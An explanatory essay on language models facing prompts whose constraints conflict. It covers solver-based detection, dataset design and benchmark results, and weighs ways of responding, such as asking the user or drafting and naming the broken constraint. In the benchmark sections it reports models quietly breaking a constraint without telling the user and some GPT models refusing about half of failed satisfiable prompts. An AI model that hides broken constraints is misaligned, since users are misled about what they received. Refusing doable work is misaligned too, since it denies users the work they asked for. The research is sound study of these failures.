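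*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an instruction, including its constraints on text, into a Z3 formula to check whether a finished response follows it. Each constraint becomes a true-or-false statement in the formula, and programs or language models judge whether it is true. Such a formula cannot reveal the conflict in the product notice because nothing in it connects the number of sentences to the number of words, so Z3 could treat all four constraints as true. The formulas for A, B and C reveal the conflict because they share the variables s and W. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction may be unsatisfiable, and that this could make a system retry forever.

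Many constraints are also hard to express as arithmetic. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen and Babikian, 2025) studies requirements for strings of characters, where solvers have known theoretical limits. It has a language model write a checking program and then looks for a string that meets the requirements. For constraints on meaning, *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) combines Z3, which handles the logical part, with a language model, which tries to write text that fits.

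Both methods can prove that constraints are compatible but not that they conflict. For constraints on tone or content, developers still have to rely on simple contradictions and human checks.

### Loopholes

Constraints that seem contradictory can still all be met. One of He and colleagues' examples of conflicting constraints requires "bank" as both a verb and a noun, and "You can bank on our bank" meets both. Another requires "strategy" before "quality" and "quality" before "strategy", which a response can do by using "strategy" on both sides of "quality". A third requires two words to be both at most five and at least six words apart, and repeating one of them solves that too.

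These loopholes exist because each constraint only requires something to appear somewhere, and a response can usually include two such things in different places. A prompt can prevent this by making at least one constraint apply to the whole response. For example, if "bank" must appear exactly once, it cannot be both a noun and a verb, except perhaps in a pun.

A very short response may satisfy constraints that apply to every sentence, even if they would conflict in a longer one. For example, a single sentence can satisfy both the ban on repeated words and the rule linking each sentence to the next. Vasileva also lists steadily rising sentence lengths and alternating short and long sentences as a direct contradiction, but a short sentence followed by a long one satisfies both. The conflict is certain only if the prompt requires at least three sentences, because the third would have to be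 both short and longer than the second.

When a required phrase conflicts with a required style, whether the prompt is impossible can depend on the reader. Another example from He and colleagues combines a formal tone with the phrase "Hey buddy, this is gonna be awesome!" A formal letter of complaint could quote that line from an advertisement, but readers may disagree about whether the letter meets both constraints. The pair is therefore unsuitable for a training set whose labels must be certain.

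Definitions can create loopholes too. If a hyphenated word such as "easy-to-clean" counts as three words towards the 12-word minimum but one towards the 50-word limit, five sentences with enough hyphenated words could meet every length constraint in the product notice. Vasileva's prompts prevent this by defining a word as anything between two spaces. The same definition has to apply to every constraint that counts words.

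A good way to look for loopholes is to have several strong models attempt the prompt many times. One success proves that the label is wrong or that a verifier is broken.

### Conflicts that exist only in the verifier

Sometimes a response meets every constraint as a person would understand it, but the verifier fails it. For example, some prompts combine a numbered list with a ban on digits. Models answered with "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit", which seems a fair solution, but the verifier looked for digits and failed the list. An audit of an earlier version of the test found 126 failures of this kind. Vasileva excluded such conflicts from the designed prompts, since a model cannot reason about how a verifier works internally.

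One of the designed contradictions may have the same flaw. Its first constraint bans digits and requires numbers to be written as words. Its second, as Vasileva lists it, is "Exactly {K} integers summing to {T}". If K is 2 and T is 10, "seven chairs and three tables" seems to meet both. The two constraints conflict only if the prompt says the integers must appear as digits.

The most common verifier error in the audit came from comments that models had added to their responses. These comments caused 3,721 of the 5,733 wrong or doubtful failures, out of 55,962 failures in total. For instance, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" but fail because it added a note saying that it had avoided the letter "j". A model that flags a conflict would often fail in the same way, because it is hard to explain a ban on the letter "e" without using that letter.

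Vasileva had models put the answer between tags and checked only that part. A training prompt should make the same distinction in its wording. "The notice must have at most 50 words" allows a comment of any length outside the notice, while "your response must have at most 50 words" counts the comment toward the limit.

### Surface cues

A model may also learn to recognise impossible prompts without understanding why they are impossible. In ConInstruct, each conflicting prompt is an ordinary prompt made longer by one more constraint at the end. This matters less in a test, but a model trained on these prompts could learn to check only the final sentence and miss a conflict between two constraints in the middle. The order also affects which constraint models obey, as He and colleagues found when they moved the new constraint before the original one. Shuffling all the constraints removes both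 problems.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for order differently in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*. They built a dataset to train a detector of responses in which a model has followed the user against a developer's instructions. The dataset has eight pairs of constraints, such as English only against French only, and at least 300 words against fewer than 50. In half of the data, one constraint comes from the developer and the other from the user, and in the other half they swap places. Each pair has 100 normal rows and 100 conflict rows in each arrangement, for a total of 3,200.

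Because of this balance, the developer's instruction alone doesn't predict the label. "English only" is equally common in normal and conflict rows. But Ma and colleagues left the user's instruction empty in every normal row, so a model trained to predict these labels could get them all right by checking only whether the user had written an instruction. A better normal row would include a compatible user instruction, such as a request for short sentences.

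One of the eight pairs is also not a conflict, because a response of exactly 10 sentences satisfies the requirement for at least five. This pair accounts for 200 of the 1,600 conflict rows. The error matters less for Ma and colleagues than it might seem, because they label a response as a failure only if it breaks the developer's constraint. But if those rows were used to teach a model to flag conflicts, they would teach it to flag prompts it could satisfy.

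Feasible twins remove most surface cues, because both prompts in a pair have the same topic and the same types of constraint in the same order. But the numbers can still be a cue. If every impossible notice had a limit of 50 words and every twin a limit of 60, a model could learn to object whenever the limit is 50. The sentence counts, minimum lengths and limits should vary so that the same limit appears in both impossible and satisfiable prompts.

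Choosing values close to the boundary also helps. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) explains that random sets of logical statements are often easy to recognise as possible or impossible, and that the difficult ones lie in a narrow region between the two. The researchers located this region for several types of English sentences and took their training and test examples from it. For the product notice, such values include word limits of 59 and 60. Users will also make larger mistakes, so a training set needs some obvious conflicts.

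Developers can test for remaining cues by training a small classifier on only part of the information in each prompt, such as its length, its last sentence or its numbers. If the classifier predicts the label much better than chance, the dataset probably has a shortcut.

### A recipe

For constraints on length, letters and layout, these methods combine into one procedure:

1. Write a template with an exact condition for impossibility, and define terms such as "word" and "sentence" in the prompt.
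2. Choose values on both sides of the boundary, along with some that are far from it.
3. Add a few compatible constraints and shuffle the order, using the same order for the twin.
4. Run the solver on both prompts. Find every minimal conflicting set in the impossible one.
5. Write a response that meets all the twin's constraints, and run the verifiers on it.
6. Have people and strong models look for loopholes in the impossible prompt.
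7. Keep each prompt and its twin together when dividing the data into training and test sets, and reserve some types of conflict for testing.

Ma and colleagues followed a version of the last step, training on their eight pairs and testing on types of task that were not among them. Their records have five fields: an identifier, the developer's instruction, the user's instruction, the task and the label. That is enough for a detector, but a model that has to explain a conflict needs to learn from more. A fuller record for the product notice would look like this:

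| Field | Content for the product notice |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, with an identifier that it shares with its twin |
| Constraints | Four entries, each with a type, a value and a position in the prompt |
| Definitions | A word is anything between two spaces; the constraints apply to the notice, not to comments about it |
| Label | Impossible |
| Minimal conflicting sets | One set: 5 sentences, at least 12 words in each, at most 50 words |
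| Proof | 5 × 12 = 60, which is more than 50 |
| Possible repairs | A limit of 60 words, a minimum of 10 words per sentence, or 4 sentences |
| Example responses | The kettle notice for the twin, and one notice for each of the other repairs |
| Verifiers | The code for each constraint, with its version |
| Origin | The template, the solver's output, the names of reviewers, and whether the prompt is for training or testing |

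The minimal conflicting set may be the most useful addition. When Sarkar gave a weaker model this set instead of a plain error message, the model invented solutions to 7% of the impossible problems, down from 79%, although there were only 14 such problems. The model received the set while it was working on the problem, so the result doesn't show that training on such sets would help.

For conflicts of tone or content, the proof field can hold a short argument, the reviewers' decisions, and a note that no solver checked the argument. Soft conflicts need a different label, along with a response that meets every constraint and the rate at which models succeed. If the solver can't establish whether the constraints can all be met and no one has found a response that meets them, the prompt should stay out of the training set.

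## What do models do now when constraints conflict?

Training on impossible prompts is worth the effort only if models now handle them badly. The best evidence comes from ConInstruct, which He and colleagues used first to ask models whether a request contained a conflict, and then to give them the same kind of request as an ordinary task. Strong models usually spotted the conflict when asked, but most did not mention it when doing the task.

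### Spotting a conflict when asked

The detection prompt shows the model a request, asks whether any of its constraints conflict, and requires an explanation followed by yes or no. For each of the nine types of conflict, He and colleagues mixed the conflicting prompts with the same 100 sound ones. They scored the answers with F1, which counts missed conflicts and false alarms equally:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

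DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) had the highest average, 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet (September 2025) with 87.3%. Small open models scored below the 49.4% average for random guessing. For example, Llama 3.2 3B (2024) scored 43.8%.

An F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes, but the published scores contain enough detail to recover this because each model's false alarms on the 100 sound prompts count in all nine sets. The counts below reproduce every score for these five models.

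| Model | Average F1 | Conflicts found within one constraint type (of 600) | Conflicts found across two types (of 264) | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 91.5% | 560 | 234 | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (September 2025) | 87.3% | 591 | 261 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 86.6% | 565 | 177 | 9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 84.9% | 537 | 196 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (tested January 2025) | 72.1% | 596 | 260 | 72 |

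He and colleagues conclude that conflicts between constraints of different types, such as a required phrase that contains a banned word, are harder to spot than conflicts within one type. That was clearly true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 67% of the conflicts across types and 94% of those within one type. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found about 99% of both. It scored below DeepSeek-R1 only because it flagged 26 prompts that had no conflict.

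Gemini 1.5 Pro found nearly every conflict too, but it also reported conflicts in 72 of the 100 prompts that had none. Its F1 score of 72.1% is poor, because a model that always reported a conflict would score 66.7% on a balanced set.

A few of these false alarms may be correct, because the sound prompts are long and the people who checked them without a solver could have missed some conflicts. I doubt this explains most of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 26, since DeepSeek-R1 objected to only eight.

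Larger models also did better when a prompt contained several conflicts. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, recognised the conflict in nearly all prompts that had more than two. A single mistaken number, as in the product notice, is harder to recognise.

### Answering the request

For the behaviour test, six models each answered 600 conflicting prompts, 100 for each number of conflicts from one to six. Nothing in these prompts asked about conflicts. GPT-4o then sorted the 3,600 responses into four groups:

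- the model answers without mentioning the conflict
- it points out the conflict and asks the user to clarify, without answering
- it points out the conflict, settles it and answers
- it does something else, such as refusing for an unrelated reason

When a prompt had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but raised the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and resolved the conflict itself in 9%. DeepSeek-R1 was best at detecting conflicts, but mostly answered without mentioning them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the conflict in 32% of responses to prompts with one or two conflicts and in 64% when there were five or six.

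On prompts with exactly one conflict, GPT-4o found 85% of the conflicts when asked but mentioned 2% of them when answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 86% and mentioned 18%.

The labels seem reliable for the models that people checked. Human annotators labelled 400 responses and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 98% of them. He and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge, and its agreement with GPT-4o, corrected for chance, was 0.746 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of 100 responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini labelled 86 as silent, while the GPT-4o judge labelled 96. The annotators agreed with the GPT-4o judge on all 100, so the difference probably reflects Gemini's mistakes. The 400 responses came from four of the models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was not among them, so the 45% figure relies on GPT-4o's labels alone.

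The first group also mixes different behaviours. Unlike *AgentHabit*, ConInstruct doesn't separate quietly changing the request from hiding broken constraints, and it doesn't record whether the model claimed to have met every constraint. The 97.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4o stayed silent about the conflict, not how often it falsely claimed to have complied.

All six models in this test date from 2024 or 2025. No one seems to have published comparable rates for models released since mid-2026, and newer models may well behave differently.

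### Which constraint gives way

A model that answers without mentioning the conflict still breaks at least one constraint. He et al. tested whether the order of the constraints affects which one it breaks. They took 100 prompts for each of three types of conflict (content, keywords and phrases) and added a contradictory constraint either before or after the original. Models were more likely to follow a constraint when it came later. GPT-4o judged which constraint each response met, and agreed with human annotators in 90 of 100 cases. The experiment did not cover length constraints.

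A later constraint seems to have an advantage mainly when it conflicts with an earlier one. When Vasileva shuffled the order of constraints in satisfiable prompts, a constraint's position had almost no relation to whether models met it, with an average absolute correlation of 0.029.

Models don't always follow the later of two conflicting constraints. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that states that John is taller than Mary, then that Mary is taller than John, and asks who is taller. Three small models all answered "John", following the first statement, and none pointed out the contradiction.

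Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, found a mixed pattern on a larger scale. They studied the standing instructions that developers give to AI agents. One set, for example, told a coding agent to refactor inefficient code, but also to leave the code alone if a requested feature already existed. The researchers used a solver to find pairs of rules that might clash, wrote realistic requests to which both rules applied, and tested four models from 2025. In 13,335 trials, the models followed:

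- both rules in 35.4%
- only the later rule in 24.4%
- only the earlier rule in 17.7%
- neither rule in 22.5%

Models followed the later rule more often overall, but results varied widely between sets of instructions. Under the instructions for ChatGPT, models followed only the later rule in 41.7% of trials and only the earlier one in 9.3%. Under those for Gemini Diffusion, they followed only the earlier rule in 45.8% and only the later one in 5.3%. Yan et al. never swapped the order of the rules, so the content of the rules could explain these differences. He et al. did swap the order, so their results are better evidence about the effect of position. Many of the pairs in the agent study were also not strict conflicts, since models could often follow both rules.

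Vasileva's impossible prompts show in more detail which constraints models drop. The 15 models date from 2024 to 2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The table shows five direct conflicts, with the constraint that models met more often on the left. "Alone" is the rate at which models meet a constraint when it is the only one in the prompt.

| Stronger constraint | Met in conflict | Met alone | Weaker constraint | Met in conflict | Met alone |
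|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include named words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include integers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | 87% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 7% | 52% |
| Put animals in the right order | 33% | 65% | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% | 47% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | 62% | 86% | Repeat no word | 2% | 47% |

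Vasileva infers from the first three rows that models favor instructions to include something concrete over abstract bans, prohibitions over requirements, and natural-sounding prose over an imposed structure. The preference for named words over a letter ban persisted when Vasileva added two to six compatible constraints. Models still included the words 82–89% of the time and obeyed the ban at most 4% of the time.

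The first two rules are hard to combine, though, because a letter ban is a prohibition and models break it in favor of the other constraint. A simpler rule fits all five rows: models follow the constraint they meet more often when it is given alone. The outcome would then depend more on which constraint is easier for the model than on its priorities.

This also bears on Vasileva's claim that there are two regimes. In the first, the model must choose between two constraints, and Vasileva suggests that it keeps the one that took more planning. The evidence is in the last two rows. As constraints are added to satisfiable prompts, performance falls faster on the ordering puzzle than on the letter ban, yet models keep the puzzle more often when the two conflict directly. The second regime covers 389 prompts with many constraints that cannot all be met. Models drop the hardest of these first, avoiding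 a forbidden word 90–100% of the time but producing an exact number of characters at most 7% of the time.

Vasileva warns that the reversal in the first regime is based on three prompts per pair and needs replication. Testing fifteen models on each prompt doesn't make up for having so few prompts. The reversal may not need a special explanation, since models solve the puzzle more often than they obey the letter ban when each appears alone.

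The second regime is hard to interpret without matched prompts whose constraints can all be met. Models rarely produce an exact number of characters under any conditions. They did so about 4.5% of the time on satisfiable prompts with eight or more constraints. When a model misses the character count on an impossible prompt, it could therefore have given up that constraint to meet others or simply made an ordinary mistake.

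Models also often broke both constraints when they needed to break only one. In the table's fourth row, 33% of responses solved the puzzle, 7% obeyed the ban, and the remaining 60% did neither.

Vasileva did not measure whether models flagged the impossible prompts as impossible, and the verifiers would have ignored a warning outside the answer tags. The study does report refusals on satisfiable prompts that models failed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of these, GPT-5.5 refused 17%, and the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused fewer than 1%. Vasileva suggests that stronger GPT models have learned to tell impossible tasks from hard ones. That is plausible, but fewer refusals on satisfiable prompts could also mean that a model refuses less overall, and telling these explanations apart would require refusal rates on impossible prompts too.

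### Why detection does not become disclosure

A model that can detect a conflict when asked might still not mention it during a task, for at least two reasons. It may not check for conflicts unless the prompt tells it to, or it may notice the conflict and answer anyway because its training rewarded answers. In the first case the model has to learn to check for conflicts, while in the second it mostly has to learn to report them.

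*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap when prompts told models to adopt two clashing personas. When asked whether the personas were compatible, models called them incompatible in 33% of responses and mentioned a tension in another 63%. During ordinary tasks, they called them incompatible in 7%, mentioned a tension in 43% and said nothing about the conflict in 50%. Every model showed the gap, and it was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. The researchers argue, probably rightly, that inability to recognise the conflict can't be the whole explanation. But asking about compatibility also prompts the model to check, so during ordinary tasks models may either not notice the conflict or notice it and not mention it. The ConInstruct result leaves the same two possibilities open, because GPT-4o raised conflicts almost every time only once a prompt told it to look for them, and it also raised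 many false alarms.

To separate the two accounts, researchers have to look inside the model before it answers. Du and Hu did this for mathematics and code in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026). Their impossible prompts include cot(−540°), which is undefined, and a line of Python that calls a text function on a number. Models often answered such prompts as if nothing were wrong. Du and Hu paired each set of impossible prompts with closely matched answerable ones, much like feasible twins.

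A language model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Du and Hu recorded one of these lists for each prompt before the model wrote anything. They removed the main patterns that answerable prompts had in common, such as topic and layout, and then computed the direction from the average answerable prompt to the average impossible one:

d = (μ_impossible − μ_answerable) / ‖μ_impossible − μ_answerable‖

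Here μ is the average of the remaining numbers for each group, and dividing by the length of the difference makes d one unit long. A new prompt gets a high score if its numbers point in a similar direction to d.

Across 11 open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, an impossible prompt scored higher than an answerable one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Neither prompt length nor difficulty explained the result. The difference also appeared in models not yet trained to follow instructions.

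Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one associated with refusing harmful requests. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087. They conclude that models recognise impossibility but that the signal doesn't reach the refusal mechanism. None of the impossible prompts they sampled produced a plain refusal in the four models they examined more closely.

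The low cosine is weaker evidence than it may appear. A model could output "this is undefined" without using its mechanism for harmful requests, and Du and Hu acknowledge that other routes may exist. They also compared impossible prompts where the model recognised the problem with those it answered anyway. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.40 with d, so recognition and behaviour were partly connected.

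The steering experiments are more persuasive. Adding d to the model's internal state while it generated text made it more likely to treat answerable prompts as invalid, and subtracting d made it more likely to answer impossible ones. In Mistral-7B, these changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those produced with a random direction. Results for other models were less consistent, and neither adding nor subtracting d worked for Qwen3-14B on mathematics. The researchers used language models to help label the outputs and did not check every label.

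### How far the mathematics and code results carry over

Du and Hu suggest that a similar gap might explain failures to follow a required format, but they did not test constraints on text. I think their result probably also applies to direct contradictions, such as a request for a response entirely in English and entirely in French. These requests break a familiar rule, as an undefined cotangent does, and strong models recognise most of them when asked.

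The product notice is a harder case because its numbers look fine until the model multiplies them. A model could easily start writing without doing the calculation, and it would then have no signal of a conflict to report.

Du and Hu's other tests also suggest limits. In tests where a question was unanswerable if a supplied passage lacked the answer, adding the direction d made models treat answerable questions as unanswerable only 4 to 24 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measured whether models leaned internally towards answering or abstaining, and this matched what they did 97.6% of the time. On unanswerable questions, models still leaned towards answering 27% of the time on average, with a range of 11% to 41% across models. The models carried information about which questions were unanswerable, but it often wasn't enough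 to stop them from answering.

Models have more trouble with contradictions that are spread through a longer text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on chains of logical premises, some with a contradictory premise added. The larger models trained only to follow instructions failed almost completely, usually following the chain and answering "True". Models trained to reason did better, but none reached 95%. Where the researchers could compare positions, models did better when the contradiction came near the end. These failures are in the models' answers, so they don't show whether the models registered the contradiction.

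Missing information does not explain every failure either. *PACE* (2026) tested requests whose conflicts depended on facts the model had to find. Even when given those facts, the Qwen and GPT models responded acceptably less often than they did to requests without conflicts.

Du and Hu's study did not cover training for explicit reasoning. A reasoning model might write out 5 × 12 = 60 before it answers, notice the problem and still not tell the user. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, usually did not tell the user about conflicts in ConInstruct. Checking whether its reasoning mentioned the conflicts would show directly how often it noticed them.

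The method in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* could be applied to other models, using varied pairs of prompts like the product notice and the version whose constraints can all be met. If a signal like Du and Hu's distinguished the two prompts before the model began to write, training could concentrate on reporting conflicts. If it didn't, the model would first need to learn to do the arithmetic.

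## Should the model ask, choose, or comply in part?

A model that detects a conflict between constraints can ask the user which one to change, write the best version it can and name the constraint it broke, offer two versions, or read one constraint in a way that removes the conflict. All of these are honest if the model tells the user what it did. Developers have to choose between them before writing training examples, and the best choice depends on the length of the text, the stakes and whether anyone is available to answer a question.

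### Ask before writing

Given the product notice, a model that asks could write:

> Five sentences of at least 12 words each need at least 60 words, but your limit is 50. Should I raise the limit to 60, shorten the sentences to 10 words each, or write only four sentences?

The arithmetic lets the user check the claim, and each of the three repairs would work.

He et al. prefer that the model point out the conflict and ask the user to choose. One of their prompts requests an email to a software developer with exactly five sentences and the opening "I hope this message finds you well". Near the end, the prompt asks for at least ten sentences and an opening apology. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out both and asked the user to choose between a five-sentence email with the greeting and a longer one with the apology.

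Proponents of asking mainly argue that users may otherwise never learn of the conflict. That is a good reason to tell the user, but a draft with a note would do so too. Unlike a note, asking lets the user decide how to handle the conflict before the model commits to a response.

The two conflicts are independent, so there are four possible emails, but Claude's question offered only two. A user who wanted five sentences and an apology would have had to notice that this option was missing. It would have been better to ask about the length and the opening separately.

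Asking adds a turn to the conversation, so someone who wanted a 50-word notice has to read a question, answer it and wait. Frequent questions may also become ineffective. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, warns that users who must confirm every trivial action may start confirming everything automatically (OpenAI, 2025). The warning concerns AI agents that act for a user, but people could treat questions about word limits the same way.

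In automated use, there may be no one to answer the model's question. Many requests reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and use the responses. OpenAI notes that the model can't tell whether a person is at the other end of such a request. If a program pastes the response into a label design, the question about sentence length could be printed on the box.

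### Write a partial version and name what was dropped

A model can also write the notice with shorter sentences and explain the change:

> Your new kettle comes with a warranty against electrical faults. Please keep the receipt in case you need a repair. Never put the base in water or under a tap. Empty the kettle after every use to keep scale away. Call the number on the box if anything stops working.
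>
> Five sentences of 12 words would take 60 words, so I kept to your limit of 50 and cut each sentence to 10. If you can allow 60 words, I can lengthen them.

A draft gives the user something usable at once. It can also be easier to judge than a question, since a user who sees that the 10-word sentences read well may realise that the minimum didn't matter.

On the other hand, the model has made a choice that the user should have made. The user may also copy the notice without reading the note, and so miss that a constraint was broken. Putting the note above the draft makes this less likely. The note also has to name the broken constraint. A candid-sounding note such as "I did my best to balance your requirements" would leave the user to find the short sentences by counting.

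### Offer two versions

In this case the model would give the 50-word notice above as Version 1 and add another:

> Your constraints need 60 words, so here are two notices that fit in 50. Version 1 has five sentences of 10 words, and Version 2 has four of 12.
>
> Version 2: Your new kettle comes with a warranty that covers every electrical fault. Please keep your receipt because the repair team will ask for it. Never put the base in water, and empty the kettle after use. Call the number on the box if anything stops working as expected.

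Giving two drafts lets the user choose without another turn, and it works well when the text is short and two repairs are about equally likely. It works less well for long texts, because one draft is always wasted. The product notice also has a third repair, a 60-word limit, which this response leaves out. A program that expects one notice might not handle two correctly.

### Reinterpret a constraint

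Sometimes a slightly different reading lets every constraint hold. For the product notice, the model could put a 12-word headline above the four sentences of Version 2:

> Please read this notice before you fill or switch on your kettle.

It would then add:

> I treated the first line as a headline and left it out of the 50-word count. With it, the notice has 60 words.

The result has five sentences of 12 words each, or 60 words in total, with 48 in the body. The user asked for at most 50 words in total, so applying the limit only to the body is a strained reading. Without the explanation, that reading would hide the broken limit.

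In other cases, a response can meet both constraints more naturally. The email in He and colleagues' example could open with "I hope this message finds you well, and I apologise for writing out of the blue." That sentence begins with the required phrase, and many readers would accept that the email also begins with an apology, though no similar reading would let a five-sentence response count as having ten sentences.

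Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, developed this approach for constraints that only appear to conflict. When a user wants a text that is both comprehensive and within 200 words, their method adds a "bridge constraint", such as an instruction to use sections with bullet points for the key details. To find pairs that need a bridge, it generates 11 responses and measures how much meeting constraint i lowers the average score on constraint j:

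w = (average score on j − average score on j when i is met) / average score on j

If responses score 0.8 for detail on average but only 0.4 when they stay within 200 words, w is 0.5. The method arranges the constraints in a tree that avoids such clashes where possible, then writes an instruction to reconcile any remaining pair whose w is above 0.3. The method reduced constraint violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting, without extra training.

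The method is useful for soft conflicts, but it cannot distinguish them from true conflicts. If no response can meet both constraints, the score on j is always 0 when i is met, so w is 1, its maximum. The method would then require a bridge that cannot exist, and the model might distort one of the constraints to produce one. A developer should therefore use reinterpretation only where the user would plausibly accept the new reading, and have the model state that reading whenever it is open to doubt.

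### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. This ranking can't resolve the conflict among the product notice's four constraints, because they all come from the same user.

The 2025 version states its rule for conflicts between instructions of equal authority in two ways that can give different results. Under the summary, the model need not follow an instruction that conflicts with a later one at the same level. The detailed rule applies only when the later instruction is in a later message. If a user asks for 60 words and then sends "make it 50", both wordings give the same result. The product notice is a single message, so its later constraints would override the earlier ones under the summary but not under the detailed rule.

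The difference also affects whether the user hears about the conflict. Under the Spec, the model should typically ignore an instruction that a later one has replaced, but if it cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so and then try to follow the rest. The model could therefore drop the sentence count silently if it treated the count as replaced, but would have to tell the user if it treated the count as impossible to meet alongside the other instructions. The second reading is better here because nothing suggests that the user changed their mind halfway through the message.

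OpenAI also advises models to look for conflicts between instructions, including unstated conflicts, and to resolve them according to the overall purpose of the request. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask non-trivial questions as appropriate. OpenAI treats contradictory information as a sign that the user may have mistyped something, in which case the model should lean towards asking before it takes any potentially costly action.

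A model following this advice would draft the product notice and add a note, because writing 50 words takes almost no time and the user can correct a wrong guess in one line. If the model also had permission to order 10,000 printed labels, it should ask before placing the order.

In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions.

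These changes seem to leave the advice on conflicts mostly the same. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Mowshowitz, the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives. For a short text, the model could cover two readings by writing two versions.

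The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This is a reason not to resolve a conflict silently, even when the model guesses correctly. If the model states its choice, the user can reverse it. But Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A developer training a model on conflicts would have to write examples of those cases.

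Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar role for the Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, with which all other training should be consistent. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Both approaches lead to much the same response to the product notice, but a developer might explain the training example differently under each. A note about the short sentences follows from the Spec's rule on instructions that the model cannot fulfil, while under an approach based on character it would follow from what an honest and considerate writer would do for a client.

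Neither company claims that its document describes what its models already do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Choosing what to drop

Unless the model only asks, it has to decide which constraint to leave unmet. Several rules for this are reasonable, and they lead to different notices.

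If the user has said which constraint matters most, the model should satisfy that one first. For example, if the prompt adds "the 50-word limit matters most, because the label is small", the model should keep the limit, though it must still choose between fewer sentences and shorter ones. A stated priority such as "Whatever you do, mention the warranty" doesn't help the model choose, because the warranty isn't part of the conflict.

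Another rule is to follow the later instruction. The model would work backward from the end of the prompt, keeping "warranty", the 50-word limit and the 12-word minimum. Five sentences would no longer fit, so it would write four sentences of 12 words. The rule makes sense across separate messages, where a later instruction is often a correction. Within one message, the order may mean nothing unless the user signals a change with a word like "actually". The rule is especially unsuitable for training data in which the developer has shuffled the constraints, because the correct response to the same request would depend on the shuffle.

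Breaking the fewest constraints leaves the three length constraints tied here. The count also depends on whether the developer treats "at least 12 words in each sentence" as one constraint or five. If it is five, the notice with 10-word sentences breaks all five. Four sentences of 12 words followed by "Please recycle." would also come to five sentences and 50 words, but would break only one.

Even when this rule gives a clear answer, the answer may be wrong. If a prompt bans the letter "e" and requires both "telephone" and "message", the model would drop the ban to keep the two words. But if the user is writing a puzzle in which "e" never appears, the ban matters more than the two words.

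A rule based on the smallest numerical miss has a different problem. Vasileva's verifiers give each response a near-miss score as well as a pass or fail. For example, 48 words score about 0.96 when the target is 50. On a similar scale, the repairs to the product notice would score as follows:

| Notice | Sentence count | Sentence length | Word limit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences of 12 words | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
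| 4 sentences of 12 words | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 sentences of 10 words | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 sentences of 11 words | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

If the model breaks only one constraint, 10-word sentences give the smallest miss. Using 11-word sentences makes the worst miss smaller, with no score below 0.90, but the notice then has 55 words and breaks both the minimum and the limit. It would not fit on a label with room for only 50 words. Near-miss scores treat every constraint as a matter of degree, but some constraints are only useful when the response meets them exactly.

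The last rule is to follow the user's evident purpose. A notice for a small label has to stay within the word limit. If the user has supplied five safety points, each probably needs its own sentence. A minimum sentence length is more likely to be a style preference, so 10-word sentences are a sensible guess for most product notices. But if a language teacher wanted students to practise reading long sentences, the model should keep the minimum length and write fewer sentences.

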